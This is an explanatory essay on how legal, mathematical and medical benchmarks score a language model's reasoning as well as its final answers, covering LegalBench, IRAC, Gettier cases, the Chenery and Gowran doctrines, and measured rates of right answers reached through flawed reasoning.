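# Right answers from faulty reasoning, and how legal and other benchmarks score the reasoning itself

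## What a benchmark scores, and what a legal argument contains

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Most benchmarks pair each task with a reference answer, which the test's builders accept as correct. Many models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning chain, before giving a final answer.

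An outcome score depends only on whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer, while a process score depends on the steps or grounds the model stated in reaching it. The two scores can differ. For example, a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer by a method that fails on almost every other fraction.

Outcomes are easy to score because a few lines of code can consistently compare thousands of answers with their references. Scoring the process takes more work, since someone has to decide what a good step looks like and then read the steps. In the rubrics of *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, some questions carry ten points for each step of the argument. A response earns them only if the steps come in the prescribed order, and its final conclusion does not affect those points.

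### The parts of a legal argument

American law schools teach students to set out an argument in four parts, called IRAC. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) defines the issue as the legal question at stake, the rule as the applicable law or precedent, the application as how the rule bears on the facts, and the conclusion as the decision. Some teachers put the facts first and write FIRAC, since IRAC has no separate place for them. Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024) tells students to give every distinct legal topic its own IRAC and says the application will usually make up most of the argument.

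*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the form with an invented company. Amy sues BusinessMart in a United States federal court. The court's power to hear the case rests on "diversity jurisdiction", which covers disputes between citizens of different states. A corporation counts as a citizen of the state where it has its principal place of business. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where the chief executive and the board work.

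The issue is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place where a corporation's high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. A lawyer applies the rule by observing that BusinessMart's chief executive and board members are such officers and do this work in California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart has its principal place of business in California.

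An outcome score depends only on the last word of the response. The score would be the same if the issue, the *Hertz* rule and the remark about the officers were missing or wrong. Suppose a model writes that a company's principal place of business is wherever its board holds meetings. That is not the test in *Hertz*, but the answer comes out right because BusinessMart's board meets in California. Or suppose a model quotes *Hertz* accurately and then reasons that the officers run the company from its factory, which it places in California when it is in Florida. Both responses get the same full mark as the sound argument.

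IRAC is a way of presenting a justification, not a description of how anyone thinks. *From Judgments to Issues* notes that legal theorists still debate whether judges strictly follow even the simpler pattern of the legal syllogism (a general rule, a fact that falls under it, a result). A grader can still use the parts of IRAC as a list of things to check.

### Errors of law and errors of fact

The first of the two bad BusinessMart responses contains an error of law, which is a mistake about what the law is or means. The second contains an error of fact, which is a mistake about what happened or what the circumstances were. Legal Action Group, a British legal charity and publisher, describes issues of fact as those about "who did what, when, where, why and how".

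Courts separate questions of law from questions of fact because the difference determines how far a higher court will defer to a lower one. According to Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), American appeal courts decide questions of law without giving any weight to the trial judge's view. They overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous, because that judge saw and heard the witnesses. English judicial review follows a similar division. The Administrative Court Blog's *Judicial Review of the First-tier Tribunal* (2025) gives a reason it calls intuitive, which is that the body closest "to the ground" is best placed to weigh the evidence.

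The line between legal and factual questions blurs at the application step of IRAC. Lawyers speak of a "mixed question" when everyone accepts the facts and the rule but disputes whether the facts satisfy the rule. Georgetown Law quotes a federal appeals court's admission that no litmus test sorts such questions neatly. A grader who has to label each of a model's mistakes as legal or factual will have the same difficulty at this step, which takes up most of the written analysis.

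On appeal, "error of law" also has a wider sense. Law Centre NI's *Appeals to the Social Security Commissioner* (2021), a guide for advisers in Northern Ireland, includes decisions without supporting evidence, mistakes about material facts, unfair procedure and failure to give adequate reasons. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from lower tribunals in the United Kingdom, likewise accepts that inadequate reasons on a material matter may amount to an error of law. A flaw in the written reasoning, which an outcome score cannot detect, can therefore be a ground of appeal. However, Law Centre NI adds that an error matters only if it could have changed the result. The narrow sense, a mistake about the rule, is more useful for marking a model's individual steps.

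### LegalBench

IRAC now appears in many legal benchmarks, as *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. LegalBench, an early one, is still in use. Guha and colleagues, a group of forty that includes lawyers and computer scientists, assembled it from 36 collections of legal data and released it in August 2023. It has 162 tasks of six types.

| Type | Tasks | What the model has to do |
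|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal question, for example whether a post on a legal-advice forum concerns welfare benefits |
| Rule-recall | 5 | State a legal rule, or answer a question about what the law of a jurisdiction permits |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Give the legal outcome of some facts under a specified rule |
| Rule-application | the same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to the outcome |
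| Interpretation | 118 | Read a legal text and classify it or extract something from it, for example whether a contract clause grants a right to audit |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identify what a passage of legal argument does, for example whether a sentence defines a term |

Most tasks are scored only on the answer. In 112 of the tasks the model chooses between two possible answers, in 35 it picks from several options, and only seven call for free text. For classification tasks, the scoring program checks for an exact match and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each possible answer. This keeps a model from raising its score by always giving the more common answer, but a model with no understanding can still score 50% when there are two possible answers. Incite-7B-Base, a small model from 2023, gave the same answer to every sample in each of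 nine tasks, and it averaged 50.1 on issue-spotting.

Rule-application is the exception, because a person with legal training read each explanation and judged it for correctness and analysis. An explanation was correct if it did not misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome and had no errors of logic or arithmetic. It contained analysis if it drew the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, governs sales of goods. If the question is about a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike, a response that names the Code but never mentions that a bike is a good can be correct and still contain no analysis.

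The hand grading revealed errors in responses that an outcome score would have passed. In one case, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. The federal court has no diversity jurisdiction because the claim falls short of the required $75,000. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, answered "no" and gave that reason, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, when coming from different states is what makes parties diverse. In another case, Ana buys a bike from David's shop in Louisiana, the seat explodes, and she sues him there. Claude-1, from Anthropic, answered correctly that the Louisiana court had jurisdiction over David, but one of its reasons was that he was domiciled in the state. The facts do not mention his domicile.

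How common was this? Rule-conclusion and rule-application use the same twelve tasks, so the averages allow a rough guess.

| Model (2023) | Right outcome | Explanation free of error | Explanation contains analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

The outcome column is higher than the explanation column by about 8 points for GPT-4 and close to 20 for GPT-3.5. An explanation with the wrong outcome counts as incorrect, so this gap would be the share of responses with the right outcome but a faulty explanation if both columns came from the same responses. But the columns came from different responses to different prompts, the outcome column is mostly balanced accuracy, and for six of the tasks the grader read a sample of 30 explanations each. I would treat the gap only as a hint of the size of the problem in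 these models, which are now three years old.

Current models score much closer together. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran 149 of them for its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 86.02%. The top score had risen by about two and a half points in more than a year, despite rapid progress elsewhere.

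A score of 88.56% means that the model's answers matched the reference answers roughly eight times in nine, on short questions that lawyers consider to have one correct answer. The score is most useful for judging how well a model reads contracts and similar documents, since interpretation makes up nearly three quarters of the tasks. It gives little information about the reasoning behind the answers. *Task organization*, the guide to the benchmark from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, supplies scoring code only for tasks with fixed answers and offers a manual gradebook for explanations. Vals AI lists rule-application among the six categories but doesn't describe how it grades the explanations. The model may also have memorized some answers. Guha and colleagues already thought it possible in 2023 that some tasks had leaked into models' training data, and the tasks have been public ever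 since.

Good marks on every type of task also don't show that a model can make a good argument. Each LegalBench task tests one type of reasoning on its own material, whereas a law student has to work through one set of facts from issue to conclusion. Testing skills separately is still useful, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) adopts a variant of IRAC because it isolates skills that a single accuracy figure would merge. But separate tasks don't test the links between the steps, and application is the step most easily left out. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), which covers patent appeals, has no application task, on the ground that connecting rules to the facts of a case goes beyond what classification can capture.

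Graders usually mark free text with a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements that an answer should meet. Because lawyers' time is expensive, they often give the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. In each task, a model must produce legal work from a folder of documents, and two LLM judges check the result against criteria specific to that task. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, third on LegalBench, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks. These figures are consistent, since a model that met each of 35 independent criteria 96.3% of the time would meet all of them about 27% of the time. But a client whose memorandum contains one wrong ground may care more about the second figure.

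Both figures also depend on the judges, which are language models and can misread an argument. An accuracy table can't show how often right answers rest on bad reasoning, or whether people or models can grade reasoning reliably enough to find out.

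## How a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and when it matters

A single insurance claim can illustrate most of the ways bad reasoning leads to a right answer. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, compares two responses that both correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, even though the insurer had validly waived it (given up its right to enforce it). The other recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover the loss.

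Zhao and colleagues give only that outline, so the following example is hypothetical. Maria's home policy covers sudden water damage, such as from a burst pipe, but not damage from slow leaks. Customers must report damage within 30 days of finding it. Maria finds that a pipe has been leaking under her kitchen floor for months, and she reports it after 45 days. After a storm that month, the insurer had written to every customer in the area to waive the deadline. Her late report therefore doesn't matter, but the insurer can still reject the claim because the leak was slow.

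### The kinds of fault

Each row of the table gives a faulty route to the rejection, and a different claim that the same reasoning would decide wrongly.

| Fault | What the model writes before rejecting Maria's claim | A claim that the same reasoning gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The insurer never waived the deadline, and Maria took 45 days. | A neighbor's burst pipe, reported after 45 days under the same waiver |
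| Inapplicable premise | The policy sets a limit of 30 days, and Maria took 45. | The same burst pipe |
| Irrelevant premise | Maria has made two claims before. | A burst pipe in the home of someone with two earlier claims |
| Missing premise | The pipe had been leaking for months. | A slow leak under a policy that covers slow leaks |
| Invalid inference | The insurer pays for burst pipes. No pipe burst, so it does not pay. | A washing machine that suddenly floods the kitchen |
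| Two errors that cancel | The leak was sudden. The insurer does not pay for sudden damage. | A burst pipe that the model recognizes as sudden |
| Guess | Nothing, or a remark that most such claims fail. | Many of the claims that the insurer should pay |

A premise is a statement of law or fact that supports a later step. A grader can catch a false premise by checking it against the file, which here includes the waiver letter. An inapplicable premise correctly states a rule that does not govern the case. It is harder to catch, because the policy does set a 30-day limit and Maria did take 45 days. The grader has to know that the letter removes the limit. An irrelevant premise is also true, but it would not decide the claim on any reading of the policy.

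When a response leaves out a premise, the reader has to supply it. Anyone with the policy can supply the rule about slow leaks, but someone who sees only the response can't tell whether the model used it. In an invalid inference, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The insurer also pays for sudden damage that burst pipes didn't cause, so the absence of a burst pipe doesn't establish whether the damage is covered.

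Errors cancel more easily in a yes/no decision than in a calculation, because reversing a yes/no judgment twice always restores it, while two mistakes in a sum must offset each other exactly. A model may also guess an answer and write out reasons that had no part in it. Researchers call the match between the written reasoning and what produced the answer "faithfulness", and a grader can't establish it just by reading the reasoning.

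These labels overlap. A response that says the insurer never waived the deadline has a false premise, while one that relies on the deadline without mentioning the waiver has an inapplicable premise. Zhao and colleagues mark the second response for omissions, because it contains no judgment about the waiver or about coverage. The invalid inference in the table becomes a valid argument with a false premise if a charitable reader adds that the insurer pays only for burst pipes. Two graders can agree that a response is faulty and still label it differently, so a count of faulty responses is more reliable than a count of each kind of fault.

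### Gettier's cases

Philosophers know the pattern from Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier was attacking the definition that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that someone who is justified in believing one statement, and correctly deduces a second from it, is justified in believing the second too.

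In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge.

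The second case is closer to Maria's. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He doesn't know where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The statement is true because of its second half, but Smith believes it because of the first. The matching statement about Maria is that either she missed a deadline that still bound her or her policy does not cover the leak. Either half would justify rejecting the claim. The statement is true because the policy does not cover the leak, but a model that overlooks the waiver accepts it because of the missed deadline.

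Smith had good evidence and made no mistake in reasoning, whereas the model had the waiver letter in its file. If the letter had been missing, the model would have been in Smith's position, and the fault would have belonged to whoever assembled the file. A grader would pass Smith's argument if they checked only whether each step follows from the one before, or whether he was being reasonable. They would have to check his premises against the facts to see that he was right by luck.

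A conclusion drawn from a false premise can be right without being lucky. If someone reads the time from a watch that is two minutes off and correctly concludes that a meeting several hours away has not started, most people would say that this person knows this. Montminy's *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (2014) explains such cases with a true statement close to the false one, such as "it is about three o'clock," that is enough to justify the conclusion.

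The explanation suggests a test in which graders replace the false premise with the truth and check whether the argument still works. If there had been no waiver and the model had miscounted Maria's 45 days as 46, the rejection would still stand after the number was corrected. In the actual case, the model's false premise is that the insurer never waived the deadline, and correcting it would leave the model without an argument.

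### How many right answers can come from luck

The share of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning depends on how easy the answer is to hit by accident. Let q be the share of reasoning chains that are sound, and assume that a sound chain always gives the right answer. Let g be the probability that a faulty chain gives the right answer anyway. Right answers then make up q + (1 − q)g of all answers, and the faulty share of those right answers is

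(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g).

If 1,000 chains answer yes/no questions with q = 0.6 and g = 0.5, 600 chains are sound and all of them reach the right answer. Of the 400 faulty chains, 200 reach the right answer by luck. So 200 of the 800 right answers, or 25%, come from faulty chains. The next table keeps q at 0.6 and varies g.

| Type of question | g | Accuracy | Faulty share of right answers | Lucky answers per 100 wrong answers |
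|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.5 | 80% | 25% | 100 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 70% | 14% | 33 |
| Open answer, such as a number | 0.02 | 61% | 1% | 2 |

The last column, g / (1 − g), does not depend on q, so readers can use it when a results table gives only the accuracy. On yes/no questions, each wrong answer implies about one faulty chain among the right answers. A model with 90% accuracy would then have 10% wrong answers, 10% lucky ones and 80% sound ones, so about one right answer in nine would be lucky. At the same accuracy on four-option questions, about one right answer in 27 would be lucky.

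Many legal questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is liable or whether an appeal succeeds. The structure of legal rules often makes some of these answers especially easy to get right through faulty reasoning. For example, an insurer pays only if every condition of the policy is met, so it can reject a claim if any one of them fails.

Suppose an insurer must pay a claim only if it meets five conditions, and a model misjudges each condition 10% of the time, independently. If the insurer should pay, a right answer never includes a misjudged condition, because the model must judge all five correctly. This happens 59% of the time. Now take a claim like Maria's, which fails only on coverage. The model rejects it 93% of the time, and 37% of those correct rejections include at least one misjudged condition. In most of that 37%, the model also recognizes the lack of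 coverage, so it has a valid ground for rejection as well as a mistaken one. In about 4% of all correct rejections, it misses the lack of coverage and rejects the claim only on mistaken grounds.

These figures rest on the assumption that sound chains are always marked right. In real tests, a sound chain can be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because good legal arguments exist on both sides. When that happens, an estimate of hidden faults based on accuracy will be too high. The formula also treats every chain as either sound or faulty, which doesn't fit a good argument with one stray false remark.

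The formula's biggest simplification is that it uses a single value of g for all faulty chains. A chain that merely leaves out a premise will usually reach the right answer, so its g is close to 1. The value of g also depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of the claims in a test should be rejected, and a model always rejects when it has no sound argument, then g is 0.8. With q still at 0.6, the faulty share of right answers rises to 35%. But a test with many late claims that are valid because of waivers would nearly always catch a model that ignores waivers. The formula helps show how a question's format affects how much faulty reasoning an outcome score can hide.

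### Why the reasons might matter

Someone who needs only the decision may not care how the model reached it. The argument for scoring the reasons as well has three premises:

1. People reuse reasons in later cases.
2. People need to know the real grounds of a decision in order to contest it.
3. Reasoning that was right by luck cannot be relied on when the facts change.

If any of these is true of a particular use, two responses with the same right answer can differ in value.

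The reuse of reasons is most obvious in courts. In countries that follow precedent, such as England and the United States, some decisions bind later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes the result of a case (who won) from the ruling (how the court resolved the disputed question of law). Later courts have to follow the ruling or point to a relevant difference in the facts.

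The encyclopedia discusses a case in which a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable even though the two had no contract. How widely that ruling applies depends on whether the bottle is classed as a drink, as something people consume, or as any article that can cause injury if its maker is careless. The result is consistent with all three, so lawyers look to the court's reasoning to decide which one applies.

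A stated reason is always broader than the result it supports. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, compares giving a reason to making a promise, because others will rely on it and the court is then presumptively committed to it in cases it can't yet foresee. Suppose a court rejected Maria's claim for lateness despite the waiver. That result would be right, but her neighbors with burst pipes, who had relied on the same letter from the insurer, could then lose claims they should win.

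A model's answer binds nobody, and most court cases set no precedent either, because the parties dispute only what happened. Reasoning can still affect later cases when people choose to reuse it. An insurer may run one model on thousands of claims, or a law firm may copy a paragraph from one memorandum into the next. The possibility of reuse is little reason to care about the reasoning behind a single answer that nobody will consult again.

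Bad reasoning can keep the person affected by a decision from contesting it effectively. If the insurer tells Maria that it rejected her claim because she was late, she will send back a copy of the waiver letter and expect payment. The insurer may be right to reject the claim, but she will have no reason to ask a plumber whether the pipe leaked slowly or burst, which is the only question that could change the result.

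In the yes/no example above, a model with 80% accuracy on one set of cases will still have about 80% accuracy on another set like it, because luck averages out over many similar cases. But a particular chain of reasoning that was lucky once may not be lucky again. If the reasoning behind the 800 right answers were applied to new facts, the 600 sound chains would be right again but only about 100 of the 200 lucky ones would be, for about 87.5% in all. Someone who wants to know which answers to build on therefore needs to look at the reasoning. So does someone who expects the new cases to differ from the old, because g may then fall sharply.

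### Right results and wrong reasons in court

American courts have two rules for a right result that rests on a wrong reason. The rule for reviewing lower courts appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering, Commissioner of Internal Revenue, v. Gowran* (1937). In 1929 Gowran received preferred stock as a dividend on his common stock, and the company bought it from him a few months later for $53,371.50. The tax authorities demanded another $5,831.67 in tax.

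The Commissioner of Internal Revenue first argued that Gowran owed tax because the company had redeemed a stock dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard such disputes, instead upheld the tax because it considered the dividend itself taxable. On appeal, the Commissioner added that the stock had cost Gowran nothing, so everything he received for it was taxable gain. The Supreme Court rejected the Board's reason, because the statute exempted stock dividends from tax, but accepted the Commissioner's new argument. It held that a correct decision must stand even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason", and that the same rule applied to the Board.

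The rule resembles an outcome score, but a new reason can make new facts relevant. The Court therefore let Gowran ask the lower court for a chance to prove facts that might defeat the new theory. Maria would need the same chance if her insurer switched its argument from lateness to coverage.

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied a different rule to a government agency in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganize the company. The Commission ordered that the managers get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest, while other holders of preferred shares would receive stock in the new company. It found no fraud or concealment, but justified the order by saying that courts had long forbidden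 people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

The Supreme Court read the precedents and found no such prohibition. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the Commission might have had the power to make such a rule, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The order could not stand on grounds the Commission had not given.

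The Court said this did not contradict *Gowran*. Sending a case back to a lower court is a waste if the appeal court can supply the correct ground itself and the result will be the same. But Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission, so a court could not make it on the Commission's behalf, just as it could not find facts in place of a jury. The Court added that judges cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it.

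Only the second of these points carries over easily to grading models, because the first concerns who has the authority to decide, and a language model has no such authority. *Chenery* is also more of an exception than it may seem. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds other than those Congress gave. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* distinguishes two tests that reviewing courts apply. In some settings, the court asks whether the decision-maker could have justified the decision. Under *Chenery*, where an agency had discretion, the court asks whether the reason the agency actually gave was lawful and reasonable. A process score applies something close to the second test.

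Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. Black complained that the U.S. Supreme Court was sending the case back only to have the wording revised. He was right about the result. When the dispute returned to the Court four years later, in 1947, the Commission had made the same decision for a better reason, and the Court upheld it.

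The conflict between the two approaches remains open. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be critical, then refused applications for flavored products without considering the plans. The agency argued that this did no harm because it had since read similar plans from other companies and refused their applications too. American law tells courts to consider whether an agency's error did any harm. If courts applied that instruction without limit, they could uphold any decision the agency would have reached anyway, and little would remain of *Chenery*.

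The Court declined to give a complete answer. It accepted that sending a case back is pointless when an error clearly had no bearing on the decision, and that it may be unnecessary when many findings support the decision and only one is unsound. But it also approved the view that courts should generally send a case back when the agency's reason fails, even if the agency would quite possibly reach the same result for a different reason. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the lower court got little additional guidance. Graders face a similar choice when a response gives one good reason and one bad one, as most of the faulty rejections in the five-condition example did.

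### Objections

High accuracy may be enough when people use only the answers and the new cases resemble the test. On yes/no questions with g = 0.5, only about 1% of the right answers from a model with 99% accuracy are lucky, and checking every chain to find them may not be worth the effort. High accuracy is less reassuring when a shortcut happens to suit the test. Suppose insurers waived the deadline in only 5% of the late claims in a benchmark. A model that never looks for waivers could reject every late claim and be right on at least 95% of them. If an insurer then waived the deadline for a whole region after a storm, the same model would wrongly reject every late claim from that region that the policy covers, and no one could have predicted this from its benchmark accuracy.

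Another objection is that people rationalize too. The legal realists, a group of early twentieth-century American legal thinkers, argued that judges often choose a result first and then find rules to support it. Courts seldom investigate whether the stated reasons for a decision were the real ones. In the e-cigarette case, the manufacturers suspected that the agency had secretly applied a stricter standard than it stated. The Court refused to look behind the stated reasons without a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

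That practice partly answers the objection. A court can judge a written justification without knowing how its author came to believe it, and a grader can do the same for a model. The premise that the insurer never waived the deadline is false no matter who wrote it or when they thought of it. However, the comparison also exposes a weakness in the case for process scores. A court is expected to apply the reason it gives to later similar cases, but nothing obliges a model to apply its reason for Maria's claim to her neighbor's. A model's sound chain of reasoning is therefore weaker evidence about the next case than a court's sound judgment would be.

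The last objection is that a short argument can be good. If a model writes that the insurer does not pay for slow leaks, that Maria's leak was slow, and that the claim therefore fails, the proof is sufficient without mentioning the waiver. Zhao and colleagues call the stated link from rules and evidence to a decision a "warrant", and they count it as complete only if it covers every ground that their reference requires. They acknowledge that this is stricter than asking for a sufficient proof. A warrant can be incomplete even when every step in it is correct. They found that on average about 40% of right answers had incomplete warrants, but that figure can include good arguments.

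Courts often keep their reasons short. Schauer reports that appeals to the federal courts of appeals rose by 110% between 1986 and 2008 while the number of judges rose by 15%, and that these courts decide many easy cases with brief opinions that set no precedent, or with no opinion. Judges may also give narrow reasons to avoid committing themselves in cases they haven't seen. Black warned in *Chenery* that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae".

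Addressing every issue is most useful when a reviewer may overturn one of the findings. If a plumber later proves that Maria's pipe burst, an insurer that had already recorded the waiver could pay her at once, but one that had considered only whether the policy covered the damage would still have to examine the deadline. A claims department might reasonably require the full analysis, while a lawyer who wants a quick answer might not. A benchmark can serve both by reporting unsound arguments separately from sound but incomplete ones.

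## How often it happens in mathematics, medicine and general reasoning

Researchers measure how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning by having someone read the reasoning behind each of a model's right answers and reporting the share with a fault. The published shares run from about 1% to more than 80%. Some of that range comes from differences between models, and a lot of it comes from differences in what counts as a fault.

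### School mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained ten versions of one DeepMind model and took 200 correctly answered problems from each. Two raters then looked for the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that gave incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

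The headline result, a fall in reasoning errors among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares figures from different experiments. The 14.0% comes from earlier work on PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that Uesato and colleagues did not grade themselves. The 3.4% is the average of two raters' results for the best version of their own model. At least one rater found a mistake in 6.8% of that version's solutions, but the two raters never both found a mistake in the same solution.

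Comparisons among the ten versions are fairer. One version learned almost entirely from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate solutions written by people. They got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%), but the raters found mistakes in the reasoning behind 19.8% of the first version's right answers and 11.4% of the second's. Measuring only final-answer accuracy would miss this gap, though its size is uncertain because the raters often disagreed.

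The best version also started from human solutions. Uesato and colleagues then trained it further against a reward model, a second model that scores candidate solutions. They had trained the reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to reach the right number with wrong reasoning.

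Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check open models' right answers on three sets of problems, and found that the reasoning behind them was faulty more often on harder problems. On AIME, an American high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number, a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) reached a smaller share of its right answers through faulty reasoning than Llama-3.1-70B, a general model more than forty times its size. The larger model skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

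### Medicine

The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs a picture quiz in which readers pick one of five answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 of these questions to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. They asked it to describe each picture, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. A physician in the relevant specialty marked each of the three parts, with the journal's explanation at hand.

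GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. Its explanations had at least one flawed part in 35.5% of the correct answers. The physicians found flaws in the image description in 27.2% of the correct answers, in the reasoning in 12.4%, and in the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

The 35.5% figure is accurate, but it includes mild faults as well as serious ones. The physicians could mark a part "partially correct" if it missed minor details or skipped steps. Under the guidelines, they were to mark reasoning "incorrect" only if it led to a wrong conclusion. The choices counted here were right, so the 12.4% must consist mostly of partially correct reasoning. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to see that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. In another,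 it picked the right condition but gave no sound reason for excluding a similar one.

The numbers also suggest that few of these answers were lucky guesses. The percentages correspond to 169 right choices, 60 of them with flawed rationales, and 38 wrong ones. Blind guessing among five options gives one right answer for every four wrong, so 38 wrong answers would come with about ten lucky ones. Most of the 60 flawed rationales therefore either contained a mistake that didn't affect the choice or were sound enough to beat chance.

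Misreading an image may not affect a model's answer, because models can often answer without the image. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested OpenAI's o3 on questions from Japan's radiology board examination. o3 got 72% right with the images and 67% without them. A model that describes a scan wrongly might therefore still reach the right answer from the patient's history and the list of options. The error would still worry a radiologist, because the written explanation would misdescribe the evidence.

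Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When a second physician marked 34 of the cases, agreement measured by kappa was 0.47 for image descriptions and 0.70 for reasoning, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The specialists who answered more questions correctly themselves also found more flaws, so the others may have missed some.

Later medical studies are narrower, and none provides a newer counterpart to the 35.5%. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* found few mistakes in the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 (2025). In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared GPT-5.0's explanations with those of a small specialized model on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the specialized model's explanation for completeness 36 times and GPT-5.0's three times. The selection of cases favored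 the specialized model, so these numbers exaggerate its lead, but they show that correct diagnoses can come with very different amounts of support. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026) examined the explanations behind 238 right answers by GPT-5.2 in Spanish health examinations. Its graders were language models, which agreed only moderately on faithfulness (kappa 0.42), and no clinician checked their labels.

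### Small models and a movable threshold

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest rates. It covers 10,734 reasoning chains from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models answered questions from GSM8K, ARC (school science) and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The total includes chains with wrong answers and chains written with extra help or instructions, so Advani examined fewer right answers than that.

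Advani's "reasoning integrity score" is the mean mark for the steps in a chain of reasoning. A program splits each chain into steps, and three LLM judges give each step 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. Each step gets the mark that most judges chose. A chain that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed. On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.657.

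| Questions | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average of the three | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The percentages show how many of the right answers had flawed reasoning. The "50–69%" in Advani's summary comes from the last row. Qwen has the highest rate, although Advani considers it relatively strong. One suggested reason is that it writes longer chains of reasoning, which leave more room for error.

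Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed chains and raising false alarms. The published rates are for 0.8 only. The next table gives calculated results for some simple chains at the other thresholds.

| Chain | Score | Flawed at 0.7 | Flawed at 0.8 | Flawed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, one wrong | 0.67 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 steps, one wrong | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
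| 4 steps, one partly flawed | 0.875 | no | no | yes |
| 5 steps, one wrong | 0.80 | no | no | yes |
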